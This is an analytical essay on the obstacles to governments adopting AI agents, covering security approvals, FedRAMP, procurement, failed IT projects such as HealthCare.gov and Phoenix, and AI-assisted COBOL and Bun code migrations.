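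Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity in commits, the small bundles of changes that a developer records together. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions offered to users, rose by 30%. The researchers estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the economy.

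Even the 30% may overstate the benefit to users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps in most of them, but no increase in the use of new apps during their first three months. It is unclear from the data whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

People held up the work because they had to check the code, combine it with other code and decide when it was ready. Unlimited free experts could have done most of that, and no law required a review or a legislative vote before release, so by the test these were mainly cognitive bottlenecks that the AI tools had not yet reached. That makes the lesson for governments less gloomy, because Demirer and colleagues say the constraint could loosen if future tools write code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. But a government has political and physical steps to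 complete as well as the same checking, so a department that hopes to gain as much as these developers did may be disappointed.

The comparison has limits, some of which Demirer and colleagues point out. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that organisations write for their own use, which is the kind a ministry would write. Software is also the field where generative AI is most advanced, so gains elsewhere may be smaller.

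### How rules harden

Some delays look cognitive but have a political cause. Pahlka's main example is a US law, the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). Government technology teams are supposed to choose the security controls that suit their system from a list of some 300. But according to Pahlka, they routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch anything, which adds months and sometimes years.

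She explains this by describing how a launch gets approved. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers, most of whom cannot judge which controls matter. To accept a shorter list, each of them would have to trust a team whose work they don't understand. Compliance officers gain nothing by agreeing, and if something goes wrong, they will be asked why the team skipped controls 210 to 244. One refusal is enough to stop the launch, so the team implements every control. Each person is acting reasonably, but the system may still end up less secure because the team spends its time on the checklist instead of on testing.

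Pahlka calls this the cascade of rigidity. Lawmakers write a flexible rule, each office below them makes it more specific, and the people doing the work are left with no discretion. She feared the same would happen to President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Its safeguards seemed to require that people could opt out of AI and appeal against its decisions. But the post office has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and it is hard to see how an appeal would work there. In another case, an official told health researchers that some programmes sending data to the agency could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out much ordinary arithmetic. The agency eventually corrected the mistake.

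Her evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the anecdotes often came from people the rules had delayed. An auditor might remember a breach that a seemingly pointless control prevented. But her explanation fits the incentives well, and it predicts that delay will grow even if no one wants it to. Jones and Tonetti's model gives a reason to take that growth seriously, because adding a task can easily reduce output when every task is essential, and each extra signature is another essential task.

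Agents could probably do a lot about the 300 controls by installing and documenting most of them and doing the neglected testing. This would shorten the delay without removing its cause. Agents would have more trouble with other layers. Pahlka cites a study of 25 agencies that had to assess how fairly their programmes treated different groups. It found that 21 had serious problems with data, which she blames largely on laws that protect privacy and limit how many questions the government may ask the public. More analysts would not help an agency that is not allowed to collect the data.

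The rules can also become too long for anyone to administer well. Pahlka says in the ChinaTalk interview that New Jersey runs its unemployment insurance under 7,119 pages of active regulations. AI could map those pages and draft a much shorter version, but it could not get the new version passed. Pahlka thinks a draft would still help, because politicians have never had to say yes or no to a clear alternative. Her interviewer, Jordan Schneider, guesses that a government could fix about 80% of such rules before it met disagreements about values. She likes the estimate, but warns that some people benefit from the silly rules. A supplier whose business depends on a complicated process will defend it, however well an AI system explains that it is unnecessary.

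### When fixed steps give way

Governments can often shorten the 120 days treated as fixed above. They waive steps in emergencies, run them in parallel, or repeal them when the delay does too much harm. Even without an emergency, the US government gave its agencies direct-hire authority for AI specialists, which freed them from some of the usual hiring rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it paid companies to manufacture vaccines while the trials were still running, accepting that it might have to throw some of them away. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, less than 15 months after it was issued.

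Changes like these can matter more than better agents. Suppose the 120 days consist of two steps of 60 days each. Running them at the same time would shorten the process with agents from 129 days to 69, whereas perfect agents would save only nine days. Agents do make it easier to run steps in parallel, because work that turns out to be useless no longer takes much effort. An agency could prepare a contract for each of three possible budgets and delete two after the vote.

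More capable AI could create pressure for such changes in two ways. First, the fixed steps would stand out more, since they take up 40% of the original 300 days but 93% of the shortened 129. Second, the delay would mean forgoing more capability. If the length of task that AI can finish doubles every four months, a system that spends 120 days in fixed steps will, on arrival, handle tasks only about half as long as the newest system can. Cunningham expects that AI powerful enough to double an economy's potential output every year would make the incentive to get around regulation extremely strong. His argument concerns whole economies, but a minister who could see that a committee was holding up a much better service would feel some of the same pressure.

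The pressure works only if the people harmed by delays can act on them, and in government they often can't. Someone waiting for a pension loses money every month but can't waive a rule, while the office that could waive it may lose nothing. Lewis points out that budget rules often stop federal agencies from keeping what they save and push them to spend their full budgets. Voters could in principle punish the delay, but Pahlka observes that policies take so long to carry out that voters are usually reacting to something from two administrations ago.

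Rivalry and crisis are more promising. Schneider expects New York's law on public servants' jobs to fall once Pennsylvania and New Jersey do without one and become far more effective, and Pahlka hopes he is right. Both admit that good ideas can spread slowly between states, as teaching reading by phonics did. Crises have worked faster. Pahlka was trying to set up what became the US Digital Service when the government's new health insurance website, healthcare.gov, failed at its launch in 2013, and she doubts the service would have come about without that failure. She is less sure that a war would push the Pentagon to reform, because Congress keeps giving it more money, which lets it put off hard choices.

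Two things could also weaken the pressure to cut controls as AI improves. First, if agents can comply with 300 controls in a week, hardly anyone will put political effort into cutting the list to 50, so capable AI may help keep burdensome rules in place by making them easier to follow. Second, more capable systems can do more damage, so a mistaken waiver does more harm. Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, since an attacker who breaks one link can do great harm. A government might sensibly drop the irrelevant controls for a simple website and, in the same year, add new ones for an agent that can move money.

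## Getting the first agents into government

Before an agent can speed up a government's adoption of AI, officials must buy it, approve its security, connect it to data, give it permissions and learn to use it. For the first agent, they must do all this without an agent's help. The argument's second premise, that a government can bring in agents without the usual delay, is therefore hardest to believe for the first agents. Later agents can enter faster only if the first ones help with the steps that take the most time.

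### Buying an agent

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI purchases at four US agencies. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the auditors that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, partly because approvals can take up to a year. They said that agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation.

Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Veterans Affairs staff who were buying a system to help with benefit claims struggled to write criteria for comparing the bids. This is a cognitive bottleneck, so AI could help. An official could already ask a public chatbot to suggest criteria, though the chatbot's developer might be one of the bidders.

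Agencies can save time by ordering through an existing contract, but they may have to accept its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did this to meet its deadlines for a tool to help communities plan for disasters. As a result, it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. FEMA has since retired the tool.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has tried to make this shortcut available to every agency. Under its OneGov strategy, launched in April 2025, it negotiates once with each supplier, and any agency can then order on those terms. By August 2025 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also runs USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models.

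OneGov now covers agents too. According to FedScoop's *GSA inks agentic AI OneGov deal with CORAS*, agencies can try CORAS's agent, Gary, in a 90-day pilot and then buy it at 40–80% off until the end of September 2027. Gary does analysis, reporting and paperwork, and a person approves every result. An agreement like this removes much of the bargaining, but each agency still has to find the money and decide what it wants the agent to do. GAO thinks it is too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best.

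### Security approval

The next requirement is the authority to operate. In *Outpaced*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) explains the process through an imaginary Pentagon programme manager buying a swarm of AI-enabled drones. She must first find an authorising official, the senior official who can accept the security risk on the government's behalf. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each with a different field, and no accessible directory lists them all.

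She then has to find out what her official wants, which may mean getting a login for a portal she has never used. Next she classifies the sensitivity of the system's data and agrees on the security controls, usually several hundred from a catalogue of more than 1,000. Her contractor installs and documents them, and an assessor, who may know little about AI, checks the result. Finally, the file goes into the official's queue. Some officials are responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff.

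Carroll looked for government data on how long each stage takes and found none, so her conclusions rest on documents and the experience of people involved. She thinks the worst delays for a company new to government come in the first half of the process, before anyone has installed a control. A cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects supports her. Some took up to 36 months, and in more than half, waiting for credentials or portal access caused delays. Claims of an "ATO in a day" are nearly always about programmes that already had an official, the right forms and automated checks.

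The rules would also make Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker harder to use. An approval covers a combination of people, processes and technology doing a particular job, so the same software usually needs a new approval when different staff use it for a different mission. Much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that it can move from job to job, but each move could require another approval.

### What FedRAMP has achieved

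Suppliers that run their agents in the cloud also go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA manages so that many agencies can reuse one security assessment of a cloud service. Under the old rules, a supplier had to persuade an agency to sponsor it, hire an outside assessor and submit a file that could be thousands of pages long. The new process, FedRAMP 20x, requires no sponsor, and suppliers show how their existing practices meet a set of key security indicators, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

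FedRAMP has become much faster, but 20x explains less of this than GSA's publicity suggests. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports GSA's estimate that approvals had taken about five weeks since 20x launched, down from more than a year. By July 2025 FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total, but GSA (2025) attributed only four of them to the 20x pilot.

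FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, gave a simpler explanation in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026). At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 of the programme's more than 80 staff worked on assessments. He moved almost everyone to that work, and within six months they had cleared a backlog of more than a hundred services. Average review time fell from a year to under 30 days, even though the programme had its smallest staff in a decade. Most of this gain came from reassigning people. FedRAMP (2025) also counts the 30 days from when a supplier submits its file, so the figure excludes preparation time.

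FedRAMP 20x, the new process, is only now reaching more sensitive services. According to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, it opened widely in June 2026, and in November the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full version at the class closest to the old "moderate" level. A pilot for the highest class is scheduled to begin by March 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. Agencies have been slower than suppliers, and FedTech reported in May that most had not yet reviewed a 20x file. A certified service may still need an agency's own authority to operate, and 20x does not cover classified systems.

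Dropping the sponsor requirement may matter more in the long run than speeding up reviews. GAO found earlier that agencies wanted new cloud services but did not want to pay for the extra staff that sponsorship required. Agents might have reduced that cost, but GSA removed the need for sponsorship by changing a rule.

### Agents that write the paperwork

The Pentagon's pilot of AI agents for authority-to-operate paperwork is the most direct attempt to use AI to ease AI's entry into government. In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*, Stanley hopes the pilot will spare people from having to "type out massive pages of documents every time", but he reports no results.

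The Pentagon had made a similar promise before. In April 2025 its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, announced a fast-track process that would use AI tools to radically shorten approvals, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. More than a year later, Stanley still put the wait at up to two years. Both officials were speaking loosely, so their remarks don't prove that the earlier effort failed, but neither has published evidence that AI has shortened the wait.

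If Carroll is right about where the time goes, agents that write documents will help newcomers less than they help programmes already inside government. The agents can't describe how a system meets an official's demands until someone has found the official and learned what the demands are. They may also be unable to submit their work. Software can already transfer compliance files automatically, but restricted access to the government's repositories prevents its use on a large scale.

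At the end of the process, a government official has to accept the risk, and she can't legally pass that decision to a contractor. If agents helped every supplier produce a file in a week, her queue might grow. Like the compliance officers Pahlka describes, she has little to gain from saying yes quickly. Congress tried to change this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires deadlines, written reasons for delays and a way to appeal against them. Carroll thinks it is too early to know whether officials will behave differently.

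Carroll sees better uses for AI, but most depend on officials acting first. If departments published each official's field and essential controls, an AI tool could match a new system to the right person. If all departments adopted a common machine-readable format, software could check and transfer the files. She also proposes replacing much of the checklist with agents that keep attacking approved systems to find weaknesses.

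Carroll's most ambitious proposal is an agent that finds earlier assessments so that other officials can reuse them. Officials often refuse to rely on each other's assessments, or don't know that they exist, so programmes start from scratch. But an agent that collected every assessment would also hold a list of the weaknesses in every system. Carroll therefore wants a trial on low-risk, unclassified systems first, and would permanently exclude nuclear command and control.

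### Data, permissions and staff

An approved agent still needs access to data. GAO reports that FEMA bought AI assessments of disaster damage without obtaining certain data rights, and then found that it could not share the results with federal and state partners. Access to raw intelligence usually requires a second approval, from an official with authority over intelligence systems. Old computer systems that agencies depend on and find hard to replace make it harder still to connect an agent to data. Connection can be quick where a department has already built a shared platform. Stanley said that the Pentagon's War Data Platform took in dozens of new data feeds in real time during a recent military operation.

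An agent admitted to a system still needs permissions within it, and one that can read a file may not be allowed to change it. An agent that only drafts reports can do its job with read access. But the argument depends on agents that install software, connect databases and change how an office works, and these need administrator access. Security staff have good reason to be careful about granting it. Carroll notes that even human security teams may cause an outage when given administrator access to an application they don't fully understand.

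Staff then have to learn to use what their department has bought. The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force places technical experts in military units to help them (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). Some people need little help. When the department added an agent-building tool to GenAI.mil, staff created about 8,000 agents within 48 hours, according to GovConWire.

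That speed was possible because the platform had already passed most of the gates. A central platform lets a department buy and approve a system once for everyone, which is the best evidence for the second premise. But users get only the models and data the platform offers. GenAI.mil started with Google's Gemini, and officials said other companies' models would follow soon. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

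### A political gate

Claude, Anthropic's model, was supposed to be on the same platform. Anthropic wanted contract terms ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and uses connected with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless" in August, but Claude was still missing from the platform at the end of the month. The dispute was over the terms of use, so a more capable model would not have settled it.

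Every supplier of large language models faces another political requirement. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes how the Pentagon turned this order into purchasing rules. In a memo of 20 October 2026, the Pentagon told purchasing staff that compliance is mandatory and supplied three templates. One helps the office requesting the model choose what the supplier must disclose, another tells bidders which documents to provide, and the third contains contract wording.

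The templates may save offices from having to write their own, and each part of the department can adapt them to the risk of a purchase. An agent could also assemble the documents quickly. However, a company that resells someone else's model may not have the necessary information. The department also still has to judge whether a model is neutral, and people with different politics will often disagree about that. A new administration could change the test, and suppliers would then have to show compliance again. The president's order took 15 months to become standard contract language at the Pentagon, which suggests that purchasing rules change slowly even when the president demands it.

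### What compounding can do

Suppose that the first agents do get in and that each adoption makes the office work of the next one easier. Adoption n then takes

F + W × rⁿ days

where n is 0 for the first adoption, F is the fixed waiting time, W is the office work in the first adoption, and r is the share of that work that remains after each round. The table uses 120 fixed days and 180 days of office work, as in the earlier example.

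| Adoption | Days if r = 0.5 | Days if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 300 | 300 |
| second | 210 | 282 |
| third | 165 | 266 |
| fourth | 142.5 | 251 |
| eventual limit | 120 | 120 |

If r is 0.5, a government that adopts one system at a time finishes its fourth after about 27 months, rather than the 39 months it would need without compounding. If r is 0.9, the fourth still takes more than eight months.

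The fixed days matter even more. Without them, the adoptions would take 180, 90, 45 days and so on, which could never total more than 360 days, so the government could in principle adopt any number of systems within a year. With 120 fixed days for each, it can complete at most about three a year unless it works on several at once.

The formula assumes that each adoption teaches the government something useful for the next. GAO found reason to doubt this, because the policies of the four agencies it studied in depth did not require officials to record lessons from buying AI. Veterans Affairs, for example, dropped a tool for spotting suicide risk because it did not improve enough on existing ones to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

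Staff do learn within individual programmes. Those on Maven, which uses AI to find possible military targets in images, discovered that their early contracts were too vague to hold suppliers to account, and wrote stricter requirements into later ones. GSA reused contract terms from earlier AI purchases for USAi. An agent could easily spread such lessons by reading old contracts and test results, if someone had kept them and gave it access. All four agencies agreed to start collecting lessons, but in July 2026 GAO still listed its recommendations to them as open.

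## What past failures of government computer projects predict

The compounding calculations assume that every adoption succeeds, but many government computer projects fail. An agency that connects AI agents to its old systems, or uses agents to replace them, is running another such project. The record of earlier projects is the best starting point for estimating its chances of success.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example of this method in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). He was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members guessed they would need about two more years. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish.

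A forecaster can start from the base rate for similar past projects, then adjust for evidence that the new case is different. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, developed this idea into what he calls reference-class forecasting. Its advantage is that past cases include the effects of quarrels, resignations and changes of minister, which planners rarely put in a schedule. Its weakness is the choice of the reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar.

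### Overruns and old systems

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half of them at US federal agencies. On average, a project cost 1.8 times its estimate, but the median project cost about what its planners expected. The average is high because roughly a tenth of the projects cost more than double their estimates. Public projects averaged 2.1 times their estimates and private ones 1.4 times.

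Beyond double the estimate, the overruns follow a power law, which means that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. On the fitted curve, the chance that a project already at twice its estimate will go past x times the estimate is

(x / 2)^(−1.3)

A project that has already cost twice its estimate has about a 41% chance of doubling again and a 12% chance of passing ten times its estimate. The researchers think this happens because the parts of a computer system depend on each other, so a fault in one can set off faults in many. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article by Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found a similar pattern among 1,471 projects, one in six of which went over budget by 200% on average.

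The true record is probably worse, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues had to leave out cancelled projects and used data that firms had volunteered. They also measured cost, and a system can be useless even if it comes in on budget.

Old federal systems take years to replace. In 2019, GAO named the ten critical systems most in need of replacement. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of them, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*. One of the other seven is not due until 2035, and another has no planned date. Of a wider group of 65 systems that agencies had put forward in 2019, they had finished 28, or 43%. Since 17 more were due within two years, many of these slow projects may yet succeed, but their delays still reduce conversion speed. Air traffic control projects, for instance, take an average of more than 12 years once the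 Federal Aviation Administration has planned them.

GAO also drew up a new list of 11 systems, between 23 and 60 years old, and found complete replacement plans for only three. A bipartisan House bill introduced in April 2026 would make agencies list all their old systems and write five-year plans for them, according to the contractor CGI (2026).

The base rate therefore depends on what counts as failure. About one project in ten costs more than twice its estimate, but 57% of the 65 old systems had not been replaced after almost six years. The Pentagon reported that only 35% of its IT projects were within budget in fiscal 2020. If failure means serious delay or overspending, one half is a reasonable rough estimate of the base rate. These figures don't measure how many projects governments abandon.

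### Three failures

HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, opened to people in 36 states on 1 October 2013. Six people enrolled on the first day. The site could not handle the number of visitors, partly because officials had decided late to make people create an account before they could see prices. Insurers also received enrolment records with errors. Dozens of companies had worked on the project, and the health department's inspector general later blamed a lack of clear leadership above all. Officials had settled important rules late, while the launch date stayed fixed. In spring 2013, consultants from McKinsey had warned them that requirements were still changing and that too little time remained for testing. After the launch, a rescue team with clear authority got the site working for most users in about two months.

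Canada's Phoenix pay system went live in February 2016, and tens of thousands of public servants then received too much pay, too little or none. Phoenix had to apply some 80,000 pay rules to about 290,000 people. The auditor general found that IBM, the contractor, had estimated the cost at C$274 million when the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot in one department instead of asking for more money. The government was counting on savings of C$70 million a year, and it replaced about 1,200 pay advisers with fewer than half as many before it knew the system worked. Departments then sent in personnel data late or with mistakes, and too few experienced advisers remained to fix the problems. In 2018 a Senate committee expected the unplanned costs to reach C$2.2 billion by 2023.

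In 2002 the British government began the National Programme for IT to give hospitals in England electronic patient records. The Department of Health signed large regional contracts within about two years, before hospitals and doctors had agreed on what they needed. Hospitals worked in different ways, and many resisted systems that officials had chosen for them. Two of the four main contractors, Accenture and Fujitsu, had left by 2008. In 2011 the National Audit Office concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records had not been good value, and a few months later ministers said they would dismantle the programme. The programme's broadband network and digital X-ray system worked, perhaps because hospitals disagreed less about what those should do.

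GAO reports that the US Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its patient records after 2001 and started a fourth in 2017. It paused the fourth in 2023, when five medical centres had the new system and staff and patients were complaining about it. Some of the causes probably carried over from one attempt to the next, though the department may just have been unlucky. If each attempt had an even chance of success, three in a row would fail one time in eight.

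### Which causes agents could remove

Agents could have helped most with coding and testing. They could have simulated a million visitors to HealthCare.gov, or calculated every Canadian public servant's pay on both the old and new systems and listed the differences. Cheap code might even have prevented some of the damage caused by budgets and politics. The Phoenix executives cut functions because their budget covered little more than half of what IBM proposed, and agents might have closed much of that gap.

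Agents would solve only part of the problem of unclear or changing requirements. They could find two pay rules that contradict each other, but someone with authority would have to choose between them. They could rebuild part of a website overnight after a late decision, so late decisions would do less harm. In the British case, the hospitals disagreed about what they wanted, and faster programming would have given them an unwanted system sooner.

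Data problems divide in much the same way. An agent can find thousands of records in which two databases give different birth dates, but often somebody has to ask the person which date is right. In contracting, agents can track what each of several dozen suppliers has promised, but they can't take responsibility for making the parts work together, which was what HealthCare.gov most needed.

AI agents would probably help least with politics. McKinsey correctly warned about HealthCare.gov months before its launch, but the launch date didn't change. Someone would also have had to be willing to act on a warning from an AI system. Federal agencies already get plenty of expert advice. GAO has made more than 1,800 recommendations on IT management since 2010, and agencies had not carried out 463 of them by January 2025. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management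 Challenges* (2025) groups the government's main difficulties into oversight of spending, ways of buying and developing systems, and staff capacity. AI agents could write code for an agency with all three problems, but the agency might still buy the wrong system.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Programmers have long regarded rewriting a large program from scratch as slow and dangerous. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to rewrite his program Bun in 11 days. Bun is a popular set of tools for building and running JavaScript software. The agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

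Sumner first spent about three hours with Anthropic's Claude working out how to express patterns from one language in the other. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for reasons it was wrong. At first the copies undid each other's work, so he changed their instructions. The copies then fixed the new version until it passed all of Bun's existing tests on six kinds of computer. The tests make more than a million checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without translation.

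Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. Some outside evidence comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who found traces of the Rust version in Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that this version was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Sumner's team knows of 19 faults that the translation introduced and has fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

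Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, admits in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the rewrite worked, though he hadn't thought the technology was ready. He still doubts the argument for trusting the result. Sumner wanted to leave Zig because Bun had so many bugs, and the tests had not prevented them. Kelley asks why the same tests should be enough to check a million new lines that no person has reviewed. The question is a good one, but the AI reviewers did catch serious faults that the tests might have missed.

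Sumner also started from a much better position than a benefits agency would. He had written the first version of Bun himself and knew how it should behave. The people who wrote a 50-year-old benefits system have mostly retired, and their code may be the only full record of how the agency applies the law. A pension agency would also have to convert decades of claimants' files, which Bun doesn't have, and keep paying people during the change. Pensioners couldn't stay with the old system for a while if they disliked the new one, as Bun's users can. They are also legally entitled to the right amount, so the agency is liable for mistakes, as Australia's government was over its unlawful Robodebt scheme.

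Translation is also a small part of the expense. In 2016, the US Social Security Administration had more than 60 million lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, according to RSN's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. That is about 112 times as much code as Bun, and at Bun's price per line, agents could translate it for about $18 million. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) reported that a person familiar with the agency's plan to upgrade its COBOL with the help of AI expected it to take three years and cost about $1 billion. The $18 million would be less than 2% of that. The comparison is rough, since the $1 billion estimate is from April 2025, when the agency would have needed more programmers, but it suggests that translation is no longer the main expense in such a project.

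### Governments try it

The plans for Social Security show how widely timetables can differ. According to Insurance Journal, a Democratic congressman said in the same month that a whistleblower had told him the agency planned to replace its COBOL within weeks or months. His colleagues asked the agency's inspector general to find out whether this could disrupt payments to more than 70 million people. AI agents might well translate the code in weeks, but the agency would then have to show that the new version paid everyone correctly. An error of one cent per payment, always in the same direction, would add up to $700,000 a month.

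Other agencies have planned for more checking. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal pensions, allowed about two years to move old systems to the cloud and have AI rewrite their COBOL. A contractor would do most of the work and agency staff would review the new code, FedScoop reported. A US Air Force unit is using language models to translate selected programs from COBOL and another old language into Java, according to Jude Stanley's *Air Force Business and Enterprise Systems Directorate Advances Code Modernization with AI*.

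MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has tried to recover the undocumented rules before anyone writes new code. *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) describes its method, in which language models turn old code into comments, diagrams and written requirements. MITRE found that models can do this reliably at scale. Paul Holland, chief technology officer of Astadia, a company that works on such conversions, uses a similar approach and says in IT Brew's *How IT pros should handle the great COBOL transition* that the process is "not autonomous". In Croatia, the state's computing provider used an IBM tool to document programs from the early 1990s that had almost no documentation. IBM claims in *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) that documentation went ten times faster and that operators confirmed its accuracy, but IBM sells the tool.

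Missing tests are also a smaller obstacle than they were. The French AI company Mistral translated 40,000 lines of Fortran, a scientific programming language, for a European energy company. The code had no tests and no central documentation. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* explains that the team first built a system to run the old and new versions side by side and compare their numbers. A benefits agency could do the same with last year's claims. However, a match would show only that the new system pays what the old one paid, so the comparison would not reveal whether the old system had been breaking the law.

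The models are still improving at this work. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models could help banks move away from COBOL (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs*). Its newest models mostly passed its own migration tests. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, argues that translation is only half the challenge, and that a migration should be judged by whether the new program keeps the old one's business rules, exact arithmetic and behaviour in daily use.

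### Updating the base rate

If half of government computer projects fail and agents remove the causes of 40% of those failures, the failure rate falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30%. The 50% and 40% are only illustrations. The 40% is harder to estimate, because someone would have to work out why many projects failed and what would have saved them.

The calculation also assumes that each failure had a single cause. Let b be the old failure rate, c the share of failures that involve a cause agents can remove, and e the share of those projects that would then have succeeded. The new rate is

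b × (1 − c × e)

If half of the projects with bad code also had some other fatal problem, e is 0.5 and the failure rate falls only to 40%. Phoenix might have been such a case, since the government could have dismissed its pay advisers too early even with perfect software. Agents may also cause new failures. If they ruined one in 20 of the projects that would otherwise have succeeded, a 30% failure rate would rise to 33.5%.

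Speed could matter more than the failure rate. In the earlier example, agents cut the time for an adoption from 300 days to 129. Suppose an agency discovers a failure only at the end of an attempt, and keeps trying until one succeeds. It waits an average of 600 days for a working system without agents, and about 184 with agents and a 30% failure rate. Most of that improvement comes from the shorter attempts. This is a strong reason to use agents on projects that can fail harmlessly, such as a tool for searching an agency's own guidance. It doesn't apply to a payroll system, because people go without their wages while the agency tries again.

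Agents might also prevent some of the worst overruns. TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work* reports Anthropic's claim that its coding tool can trace how the parts of a COBOL system depend on each other. If Flyvbjerg and colleagues are right that extreme overruns start when a fault spreads between parts, finding those dependencies early could save a great deal of money even if about the same share of projects failed.

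### The precedent of cloud computing

People who expect more from AI can object that the failure rate of these projects is a poor guide to how projects that use AI will fare. Between 2002 and 2014, no team had an AI that could read an entire old system in an afternoon and write a thousand lines of code a minute.

Enthusiasts for cloud computing also promised a break with the past. A cloud provider rents out computing power over the internet, so an agency no longer has to buy and run its own machines. In 2011 a White House strategy estimated that about $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could move to the cloud. Lewis writes that many agencies then became locked in to a single supplier, and that falling prices rarely saved the government money. Agencies made faster progress only after they improved their contracts, training and methods for moving systems. In fiscal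 2025 they still planned to spend 79% of their IT budgets on running and maintaining existing systems, though some of those systems were modern.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in cost overruns over 13 years of data, even though programming tools improved a good deal in that time. Few agencies had moved much to the cloud by 2014, so this is better evidence about tools in general than about the cloud. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob (2025) expects the older causes of slow adoption in the US government to persist by default, including scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing and little reward for taking risks. She thinks AI is even harder for governments to adopt than earlier technologies because it needs well-organised data.

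The comparison with cloud computing is only partly fair. The cloud changed where programs ran, but people still had to write, test and document them, and AI agents can now do much of that. This justifies a larger adjustment to the base rate than the cloud did. But the old cases are still relevant, because an agency that uses agents still has to settle its requirements, manage its suppliers and decide when to launch. A forecaster can adjust for each cause of failure separately, lowering the risk a lot for coding problems and very little for badly chosen launch dates.

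The objection is more convincing when an agency adds a tool without replacing anything. GenAI.mil spread quickly partly because nobody's pay or pension depended on it when it opened, and staff could return to their old way of working if it didn't help. The estimated failure rate for such tools should be much lower than for a new payroll system. But an agency that only adds tools keeps its old payroll system, which still limits what AI agents can do.

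## AI agents in public procurement and defence acquisition

Government purchasing is a good test of the argument's third premise, that agents can do the work reliably. Every purchase leaves dated records, so auditors can see whether purchasing has become faster, and losing bidders have a reason to look for mistakes. The US Army already uses AI agents to draft some purchasing documents, and the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) has used simpler software to choose suppliers for small orders since 2004. There is much less evidence that these tools get anything to the armed forces sooner.

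### One purchase from need to delivery

Suppose an Army base wants a company to repair the moving targets on its firing ranges for three years, at a cost of about $6 million. The unit that runs the ranges states its need and finds the money. Staff then do market research to learn which companies could do the job and roughly what they charge. They write a performance work statement, which describes the results the company must achieve. The contracting officer, who alone can legally bind the government to a contract, publishes the requirements in a solicitation. Companies bid, officials evaluate the bids, and the contracting officer signs with the winner. A losing bidder may protest. The winner still has to hire mechanics and order spare parts before it can start repairs.

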